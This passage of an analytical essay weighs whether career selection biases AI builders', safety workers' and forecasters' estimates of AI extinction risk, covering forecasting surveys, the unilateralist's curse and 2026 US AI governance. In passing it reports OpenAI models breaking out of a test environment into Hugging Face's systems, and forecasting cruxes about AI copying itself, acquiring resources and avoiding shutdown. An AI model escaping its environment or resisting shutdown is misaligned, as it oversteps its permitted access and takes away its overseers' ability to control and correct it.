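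We can't infer much about builders from this, because the published comparison doesn't separate experts who built AI from those who didn't. Superforecasters are a poor substitute because their low estimates of extinction risk went with low expectations of the technology. Leading builders usually have very high expectations, so if these builders misjudge the danger, they do so for some other reason. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things.

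### Concerned and sceptical forecasters in longer talks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. The 11 participants concerned about AI risk were all experts, while the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read background material and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

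At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants whose estimates had changed did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their failure to converge. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made the same point in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). He saw no evidence that the two groups would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject.

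Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group of testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They would still be far less worried than the other group. The institute calculated that a top crux could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

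The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics even regarded their own estimates for this century as worryingly high. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

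The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly against something more intelligent. Neither assumption is obviously a product of bias. Someone could hold either one before hearing of AI safety, and it could then influence which career seemed sensible to them.

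One commenter under the institute's summary thinks the failure to agree counts mainly against the concerned group. The commenter argues that AI safety workers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, which is flattering to believe, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter has a point about what each side stands to lose, although superforecasters may also take pride in not falling for dramatic stories.

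Loyalty to colleagues could affect both groups. Each found it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. They may have been sensibly deferring to people they had reason to trust, but this would also help a mistaken opinion persist.

### Changes since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025, can show who changes their mind as AI improves. It began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

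In a forecasting panel's first three waves of questions, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made much the same forecasts about AI progress. Only 7.8% of 408 comparisons between these professions showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance alone. Perhaps builders and safety workers differ more about the danger of powerful AI than about when it will arrive. The panel can't settle this, because it had only 20 industry members from five leading AI companies and didn't count safety workers separately.

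The clearest evidence that views have changed comes from a survey in April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore shrank by about half.

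On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The survey asked when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. We would hope to see such a change in people who had underestimated AI and learned from it. 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public, so the change doesn't mean that superforecasters had become gloomy.

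Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. When the survey opened, AI could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert and superforecaster expected that length to reach roughly three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

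An earlier forecast failed even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the result is weaker evidence of a general leap in ability than it sounds.

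The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the wave on harm, which closed in June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. These are new forecasts, so they don't show whether anyone had become more worried. But they do show that superforecasters can be worried about accidents and attacks, even if they have tended to give low estimates for extinction.

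Some prominent pessimists revise their forecasts in both directions. According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their predicted dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The first revision suggests that they weren't only trying to sound alarming.

### Who becomes a forecaster and who stays one

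The superforecasters' low estimates may partly reflect who had left the group. A forecaster who concluded in 2020 that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone might well have stopped forecasting and gone into AI safety. If she had taken part in the tournament two years later, she would have counted as an expert rather than a superforecaster.

But only many such departures could explain the median. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 80 superforecasters put the risk at 3% or more. For the median to have been 3% before anyone left, another 50 worried superforecasters must have dropped out. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, but a loss that large would be hard to miss. Fewer departures could still have removed the people best able to persuade the rest.

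How people become superforecasters may matter more. They mostly prove themselves in tournaments with questions about the next two years, and little usually changes in that time. These tournaments may therefore select people who expect little change, a habit that helps on most questions but hurts when forecasting a technology that improves unusually fast.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspects that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. In the adversarial collaboration, the selection was deliberate. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project,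 recommended the concerned participants. We therefore can't infer from their median of 25% what AI experts in general believe.

Some of the most successful forecasters are also worried. Another commenter noted that Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This is one small group, and its members may have influenced each other, but its estimates make it harder to argue that forecasting skill makes people less worried.

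### Forecasting progress and forecasting danger

Someone can forecast AI progress well without knowing whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals or whether people will manage to stop them. Similarly, someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted how many cars there would be in 1930 without knowing how many people those cars would kill, since that also depended on brakes and traffic laws.

Progress is still relevant to the risk. In the June survey, the median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who underestimate progress may therefore underestimate danger too. But nobody has been able to test either estimate, and the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first. Rapid progress could also bring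 large benefits. In the next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow.

Even waiting until 2100 would settle very little. The superforecasters put the probability that AI won't cause extinction by then at 99.62%, and the AI experts put it at 97%. That outcome is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'. If it happened, someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up about 51% confident in the superforecasters' estimate.

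Such small numbers are also hard to interpret. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected. Even so, an eightfold difference between two groups is small compared with that drop.

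*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides you can't see, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Two people might give very different answers without either reasoning badly, and a good record of predicting ordinary dice wouldn't show which of them was right about this one.

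More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on AI progress, but their 3% estimate of extinction risk could still prove better or worse than the superforecasters' 0.38%, depending on what AGI does.

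## Whether opposite biases cancel out as evidence

Forecasting records can't yet show who is right about extinction, so an outsider may want a simpler rule. Since safety workers lean towards worry and builders towards reassurance, perhaps she should ignore both groups or take a view midway between theirs.

If she ignores both groups, she is left with her earlier opinion, which may have come from films, friends or the one newspaper she reads. Taking the midpoint between their views at least uses what they think, but it gives the right answer only under conditions she can't check.

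### Averaging two biased groups

We can write a group's average estimate as the sum of three parts:

average estimate = truth + bias + noise

The truth here means the probability that the best possible reading of today's evidence would support. Noise comes from individual quirks, and its effect on a group's average shrinks as the group grows. If people's estimates typically lie 10 percentage points from the centre of their group, noise will typically move the average of 100 people by only about one point (10 ÷ √100). Bias is the error that members share, such as the error from how they chose their jobs, and polling more members doesn't reduce it.

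Now give the safety workers' average a weight of *w* and the builders' average the remaining 1 − *w*. In large groups, where noise hardly matters, the combined estimate is roughly:

truth + *w* × (safety workers' bias) + (1 − *w*) × (builders' bias)

The biases cancel only if the last two terms add up to zero. With equal weights, the biases must be opposite in direction and equal in size. If safety workers are five times as biased as builders, they should get a fifth of the builders' weight. An outsider would need to know how large the biases are to choose the weights, and could then subtract the bias from either group's average instead.

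The weights matter a great deal in the invented population, where people's estimates of the risk affected which jobs they took.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Safety workers alone (81.5 people) | 14.1% |
| Builders alone (860 people) | 3.5% |
| Both groups, equal weights | 8.8% |
| Both groups, weighted by headcount | 4.4% |
| Whole population (10,000 people) | 5.15% |

The midpoint overestimates the population's average by 3.6 points, so it is a worse guide than the builders' average alone, which is 1.7 points too low. Weighting by headcount works better but still gives too low a figure, because it leaves out everyone who took neither job, and about 12% of the least worried people went into one field or the other, compared with 7% of the most worried. An outsider would have to give safety workers about 16% of the weight to get the population's average of 5.15%, and she couldn't work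 out that weight without already knowing the answer.

The midpoint also depends on whether the two figures are compared by difference or by ratio. The safety workers' 14.1% is about four times the builders' 3.5%, so the midpoint by ratio is about 7%, twice the builders' figure and half the safety workers'.

The population's average may also be wrong, so two groups can lean in opposite directions from it and still err in the same direction from the truth. If the true risk is 20%, both groups are too low, and any mixture of the two is worse than the safety workers' average alone. Both are too high if the true risk is 0.5%, and the builders' average alone is then the most accurate. Something like this happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's test scores, and averaging their forecasts would have been less accurate than using the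 experts' alone.

An outsider who knew how often people with each opinion enter a field could correct for selection using only one group. In the invented population, she could divide the number of safety workers who hold each opinion by the rate at which people with that opinion enter safety work. That gives 50 ÷ 5% = 1,000 very worried people, 30 ÷ 0.5% = 6,000 in the middle and 1.5 ÷ 0.05% = 3,000 who are hardly worried, which matches the full population. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to young people, who rarely answer the phone. But nobody has measured these rates for AI, and the method is unreliable when the numbers are small. One extra unworried safety worker would add 2,000 unworried people to her estimate.

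Taking the midpoint of the two groups' estimates could also encourage exaggeration. If safety workers knew that the public would do this, they could raise the midpoint by five points by adding ten to their own estimate. Builders could lower it by less than two points, because their estimate can't go below zero. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, has described reaching an estimate of about 5% partly by deferring "at a discount" to knowledgeable people with much higher estimates. The employee worried that this encourages those people to raise their estimates further. Another person in the same discussion agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

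### The argument filter

An outsider who disregards everyone's estimates and reads only their arguments may still see a biased selection, because people mostly write arguments for conclusions they already believe. A community can therefore filter arguments, as its members find, polish and pass on the ones that support their side.

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made this case against very high estimates of AI risk in 2023. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% and thought that people who put it at 80% within a few decades had gone wrong somewhere. He observed that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments that it wasn't.

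A colleague in his group compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full-time than argue against it full-time, so a fair-minded person who looks into the subject will find a polished answer to every common objection. The same goes for Marxists and libertarians, who often sincerely feel that they win all the arguments. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will usually go and do something else rather than spend ten years refuting it. If a safety worker then asks him why he isn't worried, he will probably give a poor answer, though it might have been much better after ten years of work.

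An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the effect could be, even if everybody is honest. Imagine ten independent arguments that should each double the odds of catastrophe, and ten objections that should each halve them. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and hears all twenty will end with the same odds. But suppose safety workers have written up all ten arguments, while the objections are scattered among ten sceptics who have never met. A sceptic who starts with the same odds, knows only his own objection and hears all ten arguments will multiply his odds by 2¹⁰ ÷ 2, or 512, which gives a probability of about 34%. According to Sempere, some keen advocates say that every newcomer has a different reason for doubting them, so they have to win people over one at a time. Advocates would have this experience whether the objections were all bad or were collectively as good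 as the arguments.

Sempere suspected that social pressure also contributed. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the safety community lives, often became more worried. He thought people are more receptive to unusual beliefs, true or false, when they are away from their usual surroundings. But moving there also exposes people to more of the arguments and to more AI researchers, so they could have become more worried because of what they learned.

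An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that selection effects are everywhere and mostly harmless. For example, people probably assert sentences of twelve syllables slightly less often than sentences of eleven, but nobody concludes that they can't judge whether the longer ones are true. When people have argued about a question for decades, the employee wrote, selection usually means only that finding the other side's best arguments takes a few more minutes on Google.

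That is a good answer if the missing arguments exist and are just hard to find, but Sempere's complaint was that nobody had developed them. The employee's better answer was that effort brings diminishing returns. Even if people put ten times as much work into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance matters much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because somebody will already have thought of the important ones. This is plausible for simple objections, but less so for those that need a long research programme, such as a detailed theory of why trained systems would tend not to seek power.

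Sempere replied that the employee worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the opposite. The employee pointed out that MIRI had begun as an attempt to build superhuman AI quickly, and that its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving within a few years because he found it too gloomy. The employee had also published a long list of reasons to be less worried. These facts are evidence against the idea that someone was paying MIRI to be frightened. But Sempere hadn't accused anyone of bad faith, and he noted that the large number of medieval proofs of God can be explained without a conspiracy.

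The employee also warned Sempere that nobody could persuade him if he both discounted a worried person's arguments for being one-sided and took a balanced list as a sign that the person wasn't really worried. Sempere granted that he might be in something like this position, but said that experiments, mathematical proof and very compelling arguments would still move him, though vague ones would do so much less. He also noticed that his own essay faced the problem it described, since he had spent a few days on it and the safety community could easily spend weeks answering it.

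Incentives also filter what builders say. Machine learning has far more researchers than AI safety, and the MIRI employee thought machine learning researchers' money and status gave them reasons to argue that their work wasn't dangerous or, more often, to avoid the subject. Builders have probably also refined the argument that AI is coming anyway, so one may as well build it.

### Motivation gaps

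The same reasoning explains why critics of a cause often argue badly. A blogger who is sceptical of AI risk calls the difference in effort between believers and unbelievers a motivation gap. In his example, a man named Dave has never thought about God until two polite Christians come to his door with well-prepared arguments. Dave wants to hear both sides, but no atheists visit him. He looks for them online and finds a forum full of rude jokes and complaints about people's parents. He concludes that God probably exists.

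Dave mistakenly treats the quality of the advocates as evidence. Someone who believes that his neighbours may go to hell has a duty to knock on their doors, while an atheist has little reason to campaign, so the atheists who do are disproportionately angry, bitter or amused. Similarly, someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an urgent reason to write careful articles about it, while someone who thinks it won't has hardly any reason to write. An intelligent school-leaver who reads both sides will find professional researchers on one and mockery on the other, and may conclude, like Dave, that the critics have no good arguments.

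The argument predicts weak criticism whether or not the danger is real. If weak criticism is about equally likely either way, finding it should hardly change anyone's mind. The blogger, an atheist, thinks the less motivated side is right about God, but gives the ozone layer as a counterexample. The people who worried about it were much more motivated than those who didn't, and they were right.

A motivation gap can close when a cause starts to cost somebody money. Climate change has attracted well-funded and fairly sophisticated denial because fossil fuel companies had billions of dollars to lose. The blogger expected AI companies to begin paying for scepticism once regulation threatened their profits. Tyler Johnston's work suggests that people with links to the industry are now promoting the backlash of September 2026, so the gap is probably smaller than it was. Better funding doesn't necessarily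 produce better arguments, though, since funders may care only whether the arguments are useful.

One objection is that money and motivation don't turn insulting critics into careful ones. Good work on both sides tends to come from people who love getting things right, and many early safety workers wrote about AI when it did their careers no good. A defender of the theory can accept this and reply that motivation is necessary but not sufficient. Even a very careful person has to choose a subject, and refuting a danger she thinks is imaginary won't often be her first choice.

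The blogger advises asking how strong the sceptical case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. This is sensible but very hard, because it means guessing at arguments nobody has made. Someone who guesses generously enough could talk herself out of any well-supported belief.

### What the origin of a belief shows

People often act as if explaining where a belief came from refutes it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when such an explanation should trouble the believer, and begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is, while Harvard students who knew the same arguments mostly rejected it. It disturbed Cohen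 that he apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that such discoveries should change nothing. If Cohen had good reasons for his belief, they were still good, and he could count himself lucky that his education had led him to them. Vavova answers that evidence of your own error is still evidence. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. But irrelevant influences lie behind nearly everything people believe, so they can't all be grounds for doubt. She thinks learning about such an influence matters when it is evidence that you have made a mistake, and telling whether it is usually takes further thought.

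Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by allowing that two people can respond rationally to the same evidence in different ways. The sceptical and worried forecasters may be an example, since they started from different assumptions. Vavova points out that people can still break their own rules. A safety worker is unreasonable by her own standards if she demands a controlled experiment before accepting good news but accepts bad news from a blog post, and so is a builder who does the reverse.

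In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip considers people whose beliefs suit their interests suspiciously well. His examples include a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft, and a socialist politician, close to the trade unions, who is sure that protecting jobs at home doesn't hurt poor people abroad. Both are sincere and have fairly sophisticated arguments. Worsnip still thinks the convenience of their beliefs makes it more likely that their interests have influenced their reasoning, and that this should make them less confident.

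He distinguishes beliefs whose truth would be convenient from beliefs that are comfortable to hold. A builder would benefit if AI were safe, and also finds it comfortable to think so. A safety worker may find it comfortable to keep believing what her friends and employer believe, but she would gain nothing if they were right, since she would probably die with everyone else. So there are two reasons to suspect builders' reassurance and only one to suspect safety workers' alarm. That doesn't show which bias is larger, because comfort alone can be a powerful motive.

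Vavova and Worsnip mostly discuss what the believer should think. An outsider has an easier problem, because she can consider a safety worker's belief that AI is dangerous separately from the worker's reasons for it. If she learns that the worker would have believed this whatever the facts were, the belief itself gives her almost no evidence, but the reasons are as good as they were before. Similarly, if a mathematician stands to win a million dollars for proving a theorem, people should ignore his assurance that it is true and check his proof.

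But arguments about AI are seldom as easy to check as proofs. Many contain a step such as "a system that capable would probably resist being switched off", and a reader without technical knowledge may have to trust the author's sense of what is probable. To that extent the argument is testimony, so the author's biases matter again. Knowing that a community collected only favourable arguments also weakens the inference from "all the good arguments I have seen point this way" to "all the good arguments point this way", though it doesn't weaken any single argument.

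### The case of the philosophers of religion

The philosophy of religion provides an example of selection among experts. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,800 academic philosophers, 78% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists were also more likely to attribute the universe's apparent fine-tuning for life to a designer (74% against 13%). These were by far the largest differences between specialists and other philosophers on any of the survey's hundred questions.

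If 78% of biologists believed something that only 17% of other scientists did, most people would side with the biologists. Few atheists feel the same pressure to side with specialists who believe in God, because they suspect that the specialists believed before they studied the arguments. The survey's organisers say they can't tell from their figures whether people's opinions lead them to specialise or specialising changes their opinions. They add that there is more reason to defer to specialists if studying the subject changed their minds.

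An expert's opinion is probably better evidence if they didn't hold it before studying the subject. Decision theorists also disagree with other philosophers about Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put money into one or two boxes according to what it expects you to choose. Hardly anyone grows up with strong feelings about this problem, so the decision theorists probably reached their opinion by studying it or picked it up from colleagues. Most people, though, have some opinion about God by the age of ten. In 2005 few students had heard of the danger of superhuman AI, so it was more like Newcomb's problem. Now almost every student has heard of it, so it is becoming more like religion, and the opinions of new safety workers and new builders are probably weaker evidence than those of people who entered the field with no opinion.

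Selection may also affect how specialists judge each other's reasoning. De Cruz cites experiments in which philosophers of religion, both theists and atheists, rated arguments about God's existence more favourably when the arguments supported their own view. Researchers could easily give builders and safety workers the same set of alarming and reassuring arguments and compare their ratings. If each group rated its own side's arguments generously, neither would be a reliable judge, and averaging their ratings wouldn't necessarily cancel out the biases any better than averaging their risk estimates does.

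Two opposed camps can also leave out views that neither holds. De Cruz describes critics who complain that the philosophy of religion is mostly a contest between Christian theism and scientific naturalism, in which deism, pantheism and Hindu thought hardly feature. An outsider who took a position halfway between Christians and naturalists would never arrive at any of these. Likewise, someone who consulted only builders and safety workers would rarely hear the case that AI will disappoint, or that its worst effects will be ones neither group has thought about.

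### Evidence that is still useful

The best evidence is whatever someone with the opposite opinion can check. For example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and that is true whatever the investigators thought about extinction. Builders who doubt an alarming experiment and safety workers who doubt a reassuring one can repeat it if they have access to the model. But researchers choose which experiments to run and which to publish. If a team tries twenty ways of making a model misbehave and reports only the one that worked, the result may be accurate but misleading. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing their tests in advance and publishing all the results. They also have to infer what much more capable models would do in the world from what today's models do in tests, and they usually can't check that inference by experiment.

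Statements against one's own interest are also useful evidence. Courts have long made exceptions for them because people seldom invent things that harm themselves. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, and then hears one person's opinion. The numbers in the table's middle columns are made up, and those in the last column are calculated using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

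| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if catastrophe is coming | Chance of hearing it if not | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builder gives a warning | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| A safety worker gives a warning | 95% | 80% | 5.9% |
| A builder is reassuring | 70% | 95% | 3.7% |
| A safety worker is reassuring | 5% | 20% | 1.3% |

On these numbers, a safety worker's warning is very weak evidence, because she would probably have given it whether or not it was true. A builder's warning or a safety worker's reassurance is much stronger evidence. This is a reason to take notice of the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, or of optimism from a safety researcher such as Rohin Shah.

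The outsider can't apply the rule as if every speaker were independent, since colleagues read the same essays and discuss them with each other. Ten builders who became worried because of one memo may be little better evidence than one. It can also be hard to tell what someone's interest is. Some critics think AI companies benefit from sounding dangerous, and if they are right, a builder's warning should count for less. In the safety field, the most comfortable opinion isn't necessarily the most extreme. The MIRI employee thought that by 2023 effective altruists had most to gain from a medium-sized estimate, high enough for their funders to take seriously but lower than those of odder organisations like MIRI. If so, an estimate of 10% might come from conformity as easily as from independent thought.

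That leaves people who belong to neither group. A career in safety doesn't explain the median of 5% among AI researchers who had barely thought about superhuman machines, and a career in AI doesn't explain the much lower figures superforecasters gave. But people with no stake in a question often know little about it, and irrelevant motives, such as a wish to sound sensible, influence their opinions too. Many have also already absorbed one camp's arguments. Sempere wanted to know what people would conclude simply from working with advanced AI, but found it hard to tell because the industry had been listening to the safety community for years.

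A better source might be people who start as outsiders and become well informed. An institute could choose a few dozen scientists and engineers by lot, without asking what they thought about AI, and pay them to study the question for a year. They would have time to develop the objections that busy sceptics never write down. Some would refuse, which would introduce a little self-selection. Somebody would also have to draw up the reading list and answer their technical questions, and most of the people qualified to do that are builders or safety workers.

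## Who can act alone on a mistaken belief

Nobody decides whether to release an AI model by averaging the opinions of builders and safety workers. If any one company can release a model without the others' agreement, the most optimistic company decides, whereas the most pessimistic regulator decides if any one regulator can stop a release. Two equally biased groups can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on who needs whose permission.

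### When one optimist is enough

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with *N* agents who each judge whether a project would do good. The project's true value, *V*, is negative if the project is harmful. Nobody knows *V*, so each agent estimates it with an independent random error. All the agents want only the common good, and each goes ahead if their own estimate is above zero.

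Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. An agent rightly leaves a harmful project alone if the error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which has probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* agents leave it alone with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *F*(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten, although each is as careful as the single agent. If the five decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of going ahead would fall to 3%.

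These agents are as likely to underrate a project as to overrate it. Optimist selection would bias them toward overrating it, which we can represent by shifting every error up by 0.5. (This number is invented, since nobody has measured the bias.) A single agent then launches the harmful project 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), treats optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse, because a biased agent can make the mistake even if there are no other agents. The curse can also persist when agents are biased towards caution. If all five agents' errors were shifted down by 0.5, the chance of a launch would still be 29%, nearly twice that of one unbiased agent. So critics of the AI companies could be wrong about optimist selection and still have reason to worry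 about the number of companies.

A majority vote among builders would help, but less than it would among unbiased people. With the optimistic shift, three or more of the five would favour the harmful project 17% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means, so a vote that leaves them out is biased in the project's favour. A researcher who refused to work at an AI company out of worry is one such person. The vote could include everyone the project would affect, but outsiders often lack the information they need, and most of the public can't examine an unreleased model.

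A sixth person, a safety worker who thinks the project is terrible, might join but be able only to give advice. The chance of a launch then stays at 84% unless the advice persuades someone. If it persuades one of the five builders to give up for good, the chance falls only to 77%, because any of the other four can still go ahead. Even if it persuades four of them, the remaining builder still launches 31% of the time. A bias in the adviser's opinion therefore does little harm here, but unfortunately a wise opinion has little effect either.

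All these figures assume that people err independently. AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably similar. If all five builders made exactly the same error, they would behave like one agent and the 84% would fall to 31%. The true figure is presumably between the two.

### When one pessimist is enough

Bostrom and colleagues introduce the veto case, in which any one agent can spoil a project, with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support.

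The same calculation applies to vetoes, with the sign reversed. Suppose one person can veto a useful project worth +1. If her errors are unbiased, she blocks it 16% of the time. If they are shifted down by 0.5, as pessimist selection might shift them, she blocks it 31% of the time. Five such people, each with a veto, would block it 84% of the time, the same rate at which five optimists launch the harmful project. The symmetry objection is therefore correct about the arithmetic, and it applies again wherever cautious people can block projects.

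Often some people can launch a project and others can block it. The table combines five builders with a regulator who judges the project independently. A harmful project goes ahead only if at least one builder wants it and the regulator wrongly allows it.

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Useful project (+1) fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One unbiased agent | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five unbiased builders | 58% | 0.01% |
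| Any one of five optimistic builders | 84% | almost never |
| Majority of five optimistic builders | 17% | 0.3% |
| Five optimistic builders, with an unbiased regulator | 13% | 16% |
| Five optimistic builders, with a pessimistic regulator | 6% | 31% |

Adding an unbiased regulator to a group of optimistic builders prevents most harmful launches, but also some useful ones. A pessimistic regulator would prevent about 8 more harmful launches per hundred harmful projects, but would also stop about 15 more useful projects per hundred useful ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the added pessimism would be worthwhile only if harmful projects were about twice as common as useful ones. Optimism among builders is therefore not a good reason to want an equally pessimistic regulator, unless launching a harmful project is much worse than blocking a useful one.

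### Companies' freedom to proceed

In December 2026 American AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to train. In September the White House and six companies agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. An auditor who can't stop a release is much like the sixth person in the example.

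Safety workers inside the companies often have no more power than that. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The companies can therefore restrain themselves, but their executives decide whether to do so.

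A veto over release would also leave much of the danger in place. Mills points out that the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Some insiders want to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, which might protect the public from misuse but would still leave builders to judge whether a model was safe to train and use.

### The government's power to block

The American government acquired something close to a veto in June 2026 without a vote in Congress. An executive order of 2 June said that nothing in its framework for frontier models authorised a licensing system. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The department told Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals wherever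 they were, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response.

The law firm Steptoe reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June and that Fable returned the next day, with conditions. Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government, look for its own security flaws and report malicious use. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, regardless of what the order said.

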